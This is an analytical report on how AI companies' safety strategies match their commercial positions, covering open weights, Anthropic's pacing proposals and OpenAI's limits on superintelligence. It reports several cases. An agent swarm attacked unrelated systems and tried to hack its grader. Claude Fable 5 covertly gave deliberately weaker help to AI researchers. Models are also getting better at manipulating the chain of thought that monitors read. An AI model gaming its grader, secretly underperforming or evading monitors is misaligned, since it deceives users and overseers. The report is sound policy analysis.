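# How AI developers' safety strategies match their technical and commercial positions

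## What a theory of victory is and which positions are compared

AI companies, their chip suppliers and the governments that regulate them have published conflicting accounts of how advanced AI could turn out safely. The path an actor favours often rewards something it already has, such as a lead in capability, a stock of chips to sell or the legal power to hold back a rival.

In a July 2026 exchange about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for example, developers on each side presented their own way of releasing models as the safer one. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, defended open-weight models and argued that openness may be "one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". Its signatories included developers of such models, among them the French company Mistral. Three days later Dario Amodei, the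 chief executive of Anthropic, answered that open-weight models potentially carry a higher risk than closed ones, which stay on their developer's servers. Anthropic sells access to closed models.

The two sides were closer than this suggests. Amodei opposed a ban on open weights and wanted models tested before release to determine which are dangerous. The signatories acknowledged that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them. The companies' positions also did not always match their products. OpenAI, which sells access to closed models, later added its name to the letter, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Comparing such positions fairly requires a consistent standard for what a complete safety strategy contains and attention to what each actor stands to gain.

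### The parts of a theory of victory

Katzke and Bullock (2024), writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, took the phrase "theory of victory" from warfare, where it means a description of what winning would look like and a broad plan for getting there. In *AI Governance Needs a Theory of Victory*, they use it to mean an end state and a strategy for reaching it, and they require the two together to hold up across different assumptions about how AI develops.

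Katzke and Bullock want to reach "existential security", a state in which the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects is negligible, either for good or for long enough that people can plan their future with care. The risk must be very low because even small risks accumulate. If the chance of catastrophe is a constant 1% a year, the chance of getting through a century is about 37% (0.99 to the power of 100). They want the expected time to failure to be several hundred or several thousand years. If the yearly risk is constant, that time is one divided by the risk, so a thousand years corresponds to 0.1% a year. They also want humanity to keep its options open, which rules out a secure but permanent dictatorship.

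The strategy has to be plausible and give people something to do. Persuading every major AI company to voluntarily stop at once is implausible, and hoping for an unforeseen technical barrier involves no action. As for robustness, Katzke and Bullock expect a good theory to be a set of conditional plans, such as one for fast AI progress and another for slow progress.

Katzke and Bullock use nuclear weapons as their test case. In 1945 the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed that the United States use its temporary monopoly on the bomb to force every country outside a close alliance to disarm, fighting one or two short wars if necessary. Albert Einstein argued for world government, and the physicist Niels Bohr tried to get the United States and the Soviet Union to reach an understanding before an arms race began. The actual outcome was mutually assured destruction, in which each side refrains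 from attacking because the other would retaliate. Katzke and Bullock do not count this as a victory, since it works only as long as nuclear powers behave rationally.

By such a high standard, the companies' published accounts are at best partial theories of victory. Outside reviewers have also rated their preparations poorly. In the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, seven experts graded nine developers in six domains, and grades were lowest for existential safety. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade in that domain, a D+, while Google DeepMind got a D and the other six companies failed.

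### Strategies that researchers have catalogued

Researchers outside the companies have classified the available strategies several times. Their lists overlap heavily and include options that no leading developer has adopted as its plan.

One of these is an indefinite moratorium, in which governments would agree to stop AI development beyond some threshold and would enforce the agreement by controlling computing power. Katzke and Bullock find the case for it clear, because a world that does not build the dangerous technology does not face the danger, and humanity could lift the ban later. Enforcement would be difficult because every country would have reasons to defect, both for military advantage and for the ordinary benefits of AI, and holding them all to the agreement would take unprecedented coordination. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence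 Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a staged version in which countries first build the technical and legal machinery for restricting dangerous AI, called an "Off Switch", and later use it for an international halt.

*AI 2040*, published by AI Futures Project in July 2026, makes a milder proposal. It is a detailed scenario meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. The American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan depends on a verified slowdown in which companies in several countries scale up slowly and disclose everything except their model weights.

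The opposite position is strategic advantage, which *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* defines as the United States or a coalition of allies nationalising its AI labs, in law or in effect, accelerating development, and using the resulting dominance to keep dangerous AI out of other hands. This applies Russell's proposal for the atomic bomb to AI. Katzke and Bullock describe an end state it could produce, an "AI Leviathan": a single well-controlled system or agency with the power to enforce security on everyone. Any mistake its builders made might be impossible to undo. The winning country could also lose its own constitution. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligent system overthrows the government that was supposed to command it.

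Cooperative development falls between these and is closest to what Western governments already do. National and international rules would secure a lead for trustworthy developers, who would use it to build and spread defences, such as better cybersecurity, before dangerous systems become common. The idea draws on "defensive acceleration", a term from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* lists Anthropic among the backers of cooperative development, while the backers it names for a moratorium are research and campaign groups. A protected lead for responsible developers is attractive to a company that considers itself one. The strategy also depends on those companies behaving well, and Katzke and Bullock warn that private firms left to pursue profit should not be expected to prioritise defensive technology.

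According to the same analysis, the best strategy depends mainly on how hard alignment is (making powerful AI systems reliably do what people intend) and how soon AI will be able to replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. Neither is yet known. Easy alignment and a long wait favour cooperation. Easy alignment and a wait of under five years favour strategic advantage, because there is less time to cooperate and more pressure to race. If alignment is very hard, a moratorium is the only viable choice unless the wait is long, because it doesn't matter who builds an uncontrollable system. The analysis also ranks the strategies by how easily advocates could get governments to enact them, with cooperation first and a moratorium last. Cooperation is easy to abandon for something stricter, but a country that has raced for dominance will struggle to win back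 the trust needed for a joint slowdown.

*Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, a report by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), divides the positions more finely. It sets out nine visions and judges how each would deal with takeover by misaligned AI, war arising from competition over AI, and the concentration of power in a small group. *Visions of Victory*, a BlueDot course unit based partly on the report, describes the visions as varying along two axes: private or government control, and centralised or distributed development. The report finds that better cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable under almost every vision, while a larger American lead over China is worth much less under visions that try to preserve an international balance of power. This is its most useful finding for judging interested parties, because an actor who argues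 for a larger lead has taken a side on a disputed question, even if they present the argument as common sense about safety.

### Terms used in the dispute

A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access, so it can watch for misuse, refuse requests and cut off customers. Users of an open-weight model have the weights, so they can study the model, adapt it and keep their data on their own machines. They can also strip out its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Closed models have weaknesses too. Microsoft's letter points out that thieves can breach them and that they can fail in ways outsiders never see.

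Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. Developers routinely do this with their own models. The dispute is over large-scale distillation of a competitor's model without permission, which lets a company with fewer chips come close to a leading developer's results.

Export controls are government limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment abroad. They work because a country that can neither make nor buy enough chips will train weaker models. Distillation partly offsets their effect. According to Anthropic, it can bring China's best models to within a few months of America's, though not level with them.

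Regulatory capture is the shaping of regulation to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. It can happen without bribery. Officials often depend on the largest firms for technical knowledge, and rules with high fixed costs burden small firms far more than big ones. A large company can therefore sincerely ask for strict rules and still gain an advantage over its rivals.

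### How each kind of actor earns money or power

Sellers of model access, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, charge subscriptions or fees that rise with use. They spend heavily on training before the first sale, so they need prices well above the cost of running the finished model. They can keep those prices only while customers cannot get a comparable model for less, so a free model of nearly equal quality is a direct threat.

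Open-weight developers give that product away and have to make money indirectly. Some charge for hosting their models or adapting them to a client's needs. Some keep their strongest model closed and release the others. A large company may release weights to support another line of business, or to stop a rival from controlling technology it depends on. In every case the developer gains from wide adoption and loses from anything that delays or blocks a release.

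Chip makers and cloud companies sell computing power, no matter who built the model that runs on it. Users of an open-weight model pay only for that computing power. Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Amazon all signed the open-weights letter.

The main stake for governments is power. A government whose companies lead in AI, or whose allies make the essential equipment, can decide who else gets access to AI. A government that is further behind has more to gain from models anyone may use and from international rules that also bind the leader.

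Many organisations belong in more than one of these groups. Google sells access to closed models, releases open-weight ones, rents out cloud computing and designs its own chips. Its decision to sign the open-weights letter conflicts with its interest in selling closed models but suits its other businesses.

### What counts as a match

An actor's favoured safety strategy matches its position when the strategy rewards it for the models, computing power, revenue, legal powers or rank among rivals it already has. The two are mismatched when the strategy would weaken that position or help a competitor more. The table gives hypothetical examples.

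| Actor | A match | A mismatch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seller of access to closed models | Restrictions on releasing capable weights | Support for free release of models as good as its own |
| Open-weight developer | No restrictions on release | Mandatory tests that could block its next model |
| Chip or cloud supplier | Many developers and users running many models | Tighter limits on its own sales abroad |
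| Government with a leading AI industry | Controls that preserve its lead | Foreign inspection of its own labs |

"Rewards" here means rewards compared with the other available strategies, over a period of years. A testing requirement that costs a large developer money is still a match if it costs smaller rivals proportionally more, because the large developer improves its competitive position. A government that accepts a slowdown while behind gives up less than one that accepts the same slowdown while ahead.

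Classifying each measure in a strategy separately is also better than classifying the strategy as a whole. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei asked the United States to keep powerful chips from China, which matches Anthropic's commercial position because it would also hold back the company's Chinese competitors. In the same statement he rejected a ban on American businesses using Chinese open-weight models. This is a mismatch, because he acknowledged that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. His request for mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, is harder to classify because it depends on what the tests cost and who fails them.

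A developer's safety strategy can match its technical and commercial position whether or not the argument for the strategy is sound. Amodei doubts that wide access to capable models helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, for example, he says a model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using easily obtained materials, while a defence takes years to produce and distribute. Whether he is right depends on virology and the speed of vaccine manufacture, not on Anthropic's revenue. The signatories claim that outside researchers make open models safer by finding their flaws. That claim is about how people find and fix flaws, so its truth doesn't depend on whether a chip maker signed.

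Almost any strategy would benefit someone. A moratorium would keep trailing developers from falling further behind, and pursuing strategic advantage would benefit the government that won. Ignoring every convenient argument would therefore mean rejecting the correct one too. A match between a strategy and its proponent's interests matters most when a claim rests on the proponent's word, as with test results that only the company has seen, because the listener then has to decide how far to trust someone who gains from being believed.

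## Anthropic's case for leading the frontier and slowing it

Anthropic competes to build the most capable AI models and also campaigns for laws that would slow their development. Amodei presents both as parts of one strategy, the "race to the top". He argues that a careful company at the frontier (the most capable models at a given time and the few developers able to build them) can make the whole industry safer. Since September 2026 he has also argued for "pacing", or slowing the frontier so that safety work can keep up.

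### The race to the top, step by step

Amodei starts from the premise that many organisations can build powerful AI, so it will arrive whether or not Anthropic takes part. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that not building it would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the probability of disaster depends on how developers train, test and guard their models, rather than being fixed, and he believes good choices can make the risks "very small". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely.

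Anthropic justified working at the frontier by arguing in *Core Views on AI Safety*, its 2023 statement of strategy, that safety researchers need to work with large models because the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. Amodei now thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to teach anyone much about alignment. In his September essay, he compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because those models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Current models can do both, which makes them far more informative about what goes wrong.

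Good practices then have to spread to other companies. Anthropic publishes safety techniques that rivals can copy and risk analyses that help outsiders oversee the industry. Amodei particularly emphasizes recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes apply the same pressure, and Anthropic lobbies governments to require what it already does.

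The evidence for this last step is mostly Amodei's own account, and only the rival companies know why they changed. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite whatever practice they think it values, which would give other companies a false idea of what attracts talent. He still expects the effects to be good in most cases.

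Amodei acknowledges a more serious difficulty, which is that a leading company has more power to improve other companies' practices but also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade, because Anthropic induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and he considers even Anthropic's practices woefully inadequate. He also notes Amodei's concession that the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, the race to the top is a better argument for being near the frontier than for trying to be first. Nobody has measured how much extra influence the lead brings or how much it accelerates the field. The case for being first is also the part of the argument most convenient for Anthropic, whose revenue depends on staying ahead of cheaper models.

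### From transparency to a power to block models

For several years Anthropic asked governments for fairly little. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take. He feared that early laws would create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and tests and to report serious incidents. It helped pass such laws in California, New York and Illinois.

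Amodei says Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed that the risks had arrived. According to Anthropic, the model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Amodei now compares frontier models to aircraft and wants regulation modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified third parties would test each model for four risks: help with cyberattacks, help with making biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

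The company published the details as its Advanced AI Framework. According to the summary in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a web page with the same title as the essay, the rules would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. These developers would publish test results and regular risk reports, pay for independent reviews and protect their weights from theft. Fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

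Anthropic also wanted AI developers, itself included, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case recursive self-improvement began, as Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (2026). In recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. To illustrate a broader trend towards this, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they had from 2021 to 2025, though the volume of code is a crude measure of research progress.

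In an open letter that Mowshowitz discusses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies made a similar request. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development, so that the world could slow down later. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

### The pacing proposals

Amodei had previously dismissed even a substantial slowdown as untenable because authoritarian countries would keep going. By September he had changed his mind about slowing down, though not about stopping. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems had become better at helping to build the next generation, and he feared that this progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

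His other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. The swarm did little economic damage and hurt no one. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic, and he urged every frontier developer to act as if this one had happened at its own company.

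He proposed three steps, which need not happen in strict order:

- Embedded evaluators. Each frontier developer gives outside assessors, such as the nonprofit METR, ongoing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei considers this the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and Anthropic committed to it without waiting for others.
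- Coordination among democracies. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because the law restricts what competitors may agree among themselves.
- Global coordination. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance. Amodei wants the United States to maintain its export controls on China in the meantime.

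In Part 2 he turned these ideas into five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit, the most concrete new element, would require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days after training a frontier model before using it in research to improve later models. Amodei likens the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

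Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, presents the gap between 14 days and the recommended period as an example of investor pressure on AI companies. Amodei said that Anthropic might lengthen the wait, and that even a short one prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

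A waiting period would probably delay superintelligence only slightly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in the latest forecasting model from AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait postponed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait postponed it by 37. The exact figures depend on the forecasting model's assumptions, but the effect is small because researchers keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

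Amodei had written in September that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. A delay of 126 days is about a third of one year. The speed limit is only one of his five principles, and together they might achieve more, but the wait that Anthropic has adopted achieves much less. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He originally described Amodei as proposing to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 when the driver needed to stop, but changed the 50 to 85 after reading about the 14 days.

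### Slowing down without losing the lead

Amodei claims that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". The claim about commercial advantage is plausible if every serious competitor slows down by the same amount. Each company would earn money from its next model later than planned, but none would lose customers to a rival that kept going.

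The national half is harder to reconcile with Amodei's own figures. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If democracies slowed down by "a year or two", they could use up that entire lead unless China also slowed down or export controls held it back by a similar amount. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei relies partly on such controls, asking Congress for three bills, and partly on the existing lead, which he considers large enough for reasonable precautions.

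Eli Lifland of AI Futures Project thinks this greatly underestimates the problem. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than the American lead allows, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind. He and Amodei disagree mainly about how long alignment research will take. Amodei's plan might work with a modest sacrifice if a year or two is enough, but a plan that preserves everyone's rank is too weak if the research takes much longer.

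Stefan Bauschard questions whether the lead matters as much as Amodei assumes. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But in *The Race to What?* (2026) he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", and asks which capabilities the lead would involve, how large it would have to be and how it would produce military domination. He adds that if AI became powerful enough to outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances, there would be little reason to assume the United States would still control it.

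### Whether every proposal benefits Anthropic

The strategy rewards several things Anthropic already has. It treats being at the frontier as useful for safety, and it would require other companies to run the kinds of tests Anthropic already runs. A reputation for care also helps sell models to businesses, which have reason to worry about security and reliability. If everyone slows down together, the leading company is likely to stay ahead.

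Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's proposals "all benefit Anthropic" and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. He believes Amodei is sincere, but observes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". At the time, Anthropic was leading the AI race, had reported two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public, which it did in November.

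Judging the measures one at a time gives a more mixed result.

| Measure | What Anthropic gains | What Anthropic gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mandatory tests and a power to block releases | Rivals must pay for testing that it already does | A regulator could block its own next model |
| Embedded evaluators | More trust from customers and officials | Outsiders can see and report its failures |
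| Waiting period for new models | Its closest rivals must also wait, if this becomes law | Its own research slows down, alone until then |
| Coordinated slowdown | It keeps its rank and faces less pressure to spend | It loses the chance to pull further ahead |
| Export controls | Chinese competitors get fewer chips | Very little, since it does not sell chips |
| Stricter state laws and full liability for harm | Very little | It must follow several sets of rules and can face more lawsuits |

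Export controls match Anthropic's position most clearly, while its support for state laws and liability is the clearest mismatch. In a passage of Part 2 that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei writes that AI legislation should not weaken companies' existing responsibility for harm, so a company that complied with the new rules could still be liable if it had failed to take reasonable care. A company seeking regulatory capture would ordinarily ask for the opposite, since large companies often accept regulation in exchange for protection from lawsuits.

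Amodei's position on state laws has also become more costly for Anthropic. A single national standard is usually cheaper for a company than many state ones, and critics of federal override fear that companies would accept a weak national law to get rid of stronger state laws. In 2025 Amodei publicly opposed an attempt to block state regulation without putting federal rules in its place. In June 2026 Anthropic was willing to let Congress override state laws on frontier safety, but only through a federal law at least as strong as its own framework, and it wanted states to keep their powers over matters such as child safety. By November Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states could exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz, who criticises much else in the essay, strongly agrees with him on this and on liability.

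These positions weaken Karpf's claim that all the proposals benefit Anthropic, although he was writing two months before Part 2. He also says that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, which is hard to reconcile with the June proposal to let the government block models. His argument is stronger for the measures Anthropic has adopted voluntarily, because it can withdraw from them. Investors may not mind even when these measures slow the company down. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei announced the waiting period and a delay to the company's next training run, according to a Reuters report that Parekh relays in *AI* (2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that shareholders expected a serious loss.

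Karpf criticizes the embedded evaluators in most detail. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that bank supervision works because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also doubts that the evaluators can stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that evaluators who earn a fifth of what Anthropic's staff earn will eventually apply to work there, and that evaluators who earn the same will depend on funders with a stake in the company. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

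Amodei wants to solve the enforcement problem by making evaluators a legal requirement, which he asked for in September and included in his legislative principles in November. When Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October, it said it could not veto the evaluators' reports, though it could require narrow redactions. The arrangement gives outsiders more information than they had before, but it depends on the company's consent until a law passes. Even a law would not close the pay gap unless someone other than the AI companies funded competitive salaries.

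### Whether a slowdown entrenches the largest firms

Other critics worry more about the dominance of the leading companies as a group than about Anthropic's rank. Allyn (2026), in the NPR report *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, relays the view that a slowdown could consolidate these companies' power just as many others are trying to catch up. Albergotti (2026), in Semafor's *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race to build the largest models may not be the best sales pitch. An agreement to train less often could spare all the developers an expense that none could safely cut alone.

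Whether a slowdown protects the leading companies depends on which companies it applies to. If only the leaders slow down, smaller companies can catch up. Anthropic's own 14-day wait works this way because it applies only to models that advance the frontier, which a trailing developer's models don't. A ceiling on every company's capabilities would protect the leaders, because no challenger could overtake them. Expensive testing rules can also hurt challengers.

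Anthropic's framework deals fairly well with testing costs, because start-ups fall below its thresholds and a company that spends $1 billion on AI research can afford an independent evaluation. It does less to help a well-funded challenger, which would face the full rules, and possibly limits on the rate of progress, as soon as it seriously threatened to overtake the leaders. The worry about entrenchment is therefore stronger for the coordinated slowdown, whose terms are still vague, than for mandatory testing.

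Coordination between AI companies also raises an antitrust objection. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, because such agreements let them keep prices high. AI companies have asked for an exemption so that they can discuss pacing. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse". Amodei acknowledged the legal problem in September and said that some forms of coordination would need government support. The legislation he proposed in November answers the objection better, because companies that obey a legal limit on the pace of development don't have to negotiate one privately with their rivals. Lawmakers could still write a limit that favors the leading companies, but they would have to do so in public.

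### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic used a safety argument to restrict what its potential competitors could do. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. The company had earlier judged models of that class too dangerous for the public because they were so good at finding software flaws, but it said new safeguards had made this one safe for general use. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that the release came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares.

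One of those safeguards applied to people developing frontier AI models, for example by building training infrastructure. Fable 5 openly passed users who asked about dangerous topics in cybersecurity or biology to a less powerful model, but it answered requests for help with frontier AI development itself, giving deliberately weaker help without telling the user. Anthropic had disclosed the policy in the model's system card, the technical document that accompanies a release, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, as Goldman noted. But individual users had no way to tell when it was happening.

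The safety reason followed from Anthropic's concerns about speed. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reproduces a passage of the system card in which Anthropic worried about accelerating AI development as a whole, and in particular about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards".

Researchers objected at once. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, calling the hidden downgrade "shockingly hostile". Will Brown of Prime Intellect, an open-source AI company, said it felt as if Anthropic didn't trust anybody else to do AI research, according to The Next Web (2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis said the model was degrading the firm's work on running AI models efficiently.

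Anthropic changed the policy within about a day. WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* reported that the company would make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff", Anthropic told the magazine in an apology that The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* also quoted. The restriction remained, but if Anthropic suspected that someone was using the model to build a highly capable AI, it would now tell them that it was refusing the request or sending it to a weaker model.

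The safety reason and the commercial one are unusually hard to separate here, because both are reasons to limit people who are building rival models. Secrecy may have made the limit harder to evade, but it also meant that customers paid for worse answers and that researchers could draw false conclusions from them. Anthropic also applied its stated reason unevenly. If its models speed up AI development, they do so at Anthropic too, where engineers were already using them to write far more code. Anthropic could reply that its own safeguards are better, but outsiders would have to accept its judgement of itself. The wait it adopted in November does apply the concern about speed to its own researchers, for the first 14 days after it trains each new frontier model.

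## The cases made by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other closed-model developers

For most of its history, OpenAI has argued that the safest way to develop AI is to release it early and in small steps, though it now asks for shared limits on AI, as Anthropic does. Google DeepMind relies more on technical research, while xAI, Microsoft and Safe Superintelligence each have their own idea of what a safe superintelligence would be or how to build one. None of these companies gives away its strongest model, but they differ in what else they own.

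### Releasing models early to learn from them

In 2019 OpenAI hesitated to release the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, because it did not know how the release would affect society. In *Our principles* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calls that worry misplaced in hindsight. He says the worry led OpenAI to "iterative deployment", which he considers one of the most important things the company has worked out.

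OpenAI explains in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it wants to test AI systems in the real world because it does not assume that theory alone can predict every problem. Each release shows how people use and misuse a model, so the developer can correct the next one. Gradual releases also give everyone else time to adapt. For instance, software companies can repair the flaws that one model finds in their products before a stronger model arrives. If a developer kept its AI secret until it was very powerful, the public would have to adapt to the whole change at once.

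Iterative deployment works only if each step is small enough that society can repair the worst mistake. Society can usually repair the harm from a chatbot's bad advice, but it may not be able to repair the harm from a model that helps someone create a new pathogen. Altman expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious problems before it goes further. The public also learns nothing from iterative deployment about a model that its developer uses only internally. That gap grows as AI does more AI research, because a company's best model can help build its successor before any customer has tried it.

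The strategy suits a company with a mass consumer product. In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, on the technology site Stratechery, Brockman discussed whether having a billion users is a disadvantage. Serving them takes computing power that could go to research. But each release to so many users also brings OpenAI subscriptions and information about what people want, as well as lessons about safety.

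Altman also defends wide release as a protection against concentrated power. He contrasts a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence with one in which power is spread widely among people. He repeated the warning about concentration in an August interview covered in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). But ChatGPT's subscribers have only access to AI, not control over it. Altman wants democratic processes to settle the key decisions about AI. Until they do, wide access brings OpenAI more customers while taking little power away from the company.

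OpenAI's views on regulation follow a similar pattern. In *AI progress and recommendations*, it argued that almost all uses of AI with roughly the capabilities available at the time should face minimal new rules, and it treated superintelligence as a separate case. Saving the strictest rules for the most dangerous systems is reasonable, and doing so would also have spared the products OpenAI was already selling.

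### OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence

OpenAI set out its current position in *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman and Brockman published on 30 November 2026. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. They therefore want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. All frontier developers would share these standards, so that a careful company did not fall behind a careless one. Altman and Brockman still want companies to compete, partly because they think competition helps prevent a concentration of power.

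The first threshold would depend on monitorability, or whether developers can reliably track what a model is doing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had explained the concern in September in *An Alien Mind* (2026). Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI rewards the result and tries not to reward or penalize this written "chain of thought", so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. A monitor can then read it for signs of trouble.

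Pachocki calls this OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work, but says the company can rely on it less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that OpenAI must supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and stronger pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) lets them solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

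OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hide the chain of thought from users. In a footnote, Pachocki says that preventing distillation was a secondary purpose and that monitoring was the bigger priority. The same design served both purposes, so only OpenAI's internal records could confirm that ranking.

In a commentary on the essay, Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on education technology, calls the November proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. The essay is easy to read that way. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. According to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they also do not mention government involvement,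 although Amodei had published detailed legislative proposals only hours earlier.

OpenAI has been more specific elsewhere. In his September essay, Pachocki called for mandatory safety standards that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Later that month, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, the company asked for common measurements and incident reporting across countries, and said the United States should lead. OpenAI therefore supports outside enforcement in principle but has not called for it to apply to the limits it now proposes.

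A shared ceiling would benefit OpenAI by holding back any competitor about to pull away from it. Willison observed that GPT-6.2 Astra scores slightly below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on various benchmarks, so the company has a realistic reason to worry about this. But the ceiling would bind OpenAI too. The company has also already accepted a disadvantage by publishing figures about its own progress, which Pachocki acknowledged give competitors a clearer picture of where it stands.

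### How perplexity works

Those figures measure perplexity, which Pachocki (2026) proposes as a shared yardstick in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity is lower, and therefore better, when the model typically gave more probability to the tokens that actually followed.

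Suppose a text has three tokens and a model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4, which is the model's typical probability for a correct token. Perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4 would have a perplexity of about 2.5.

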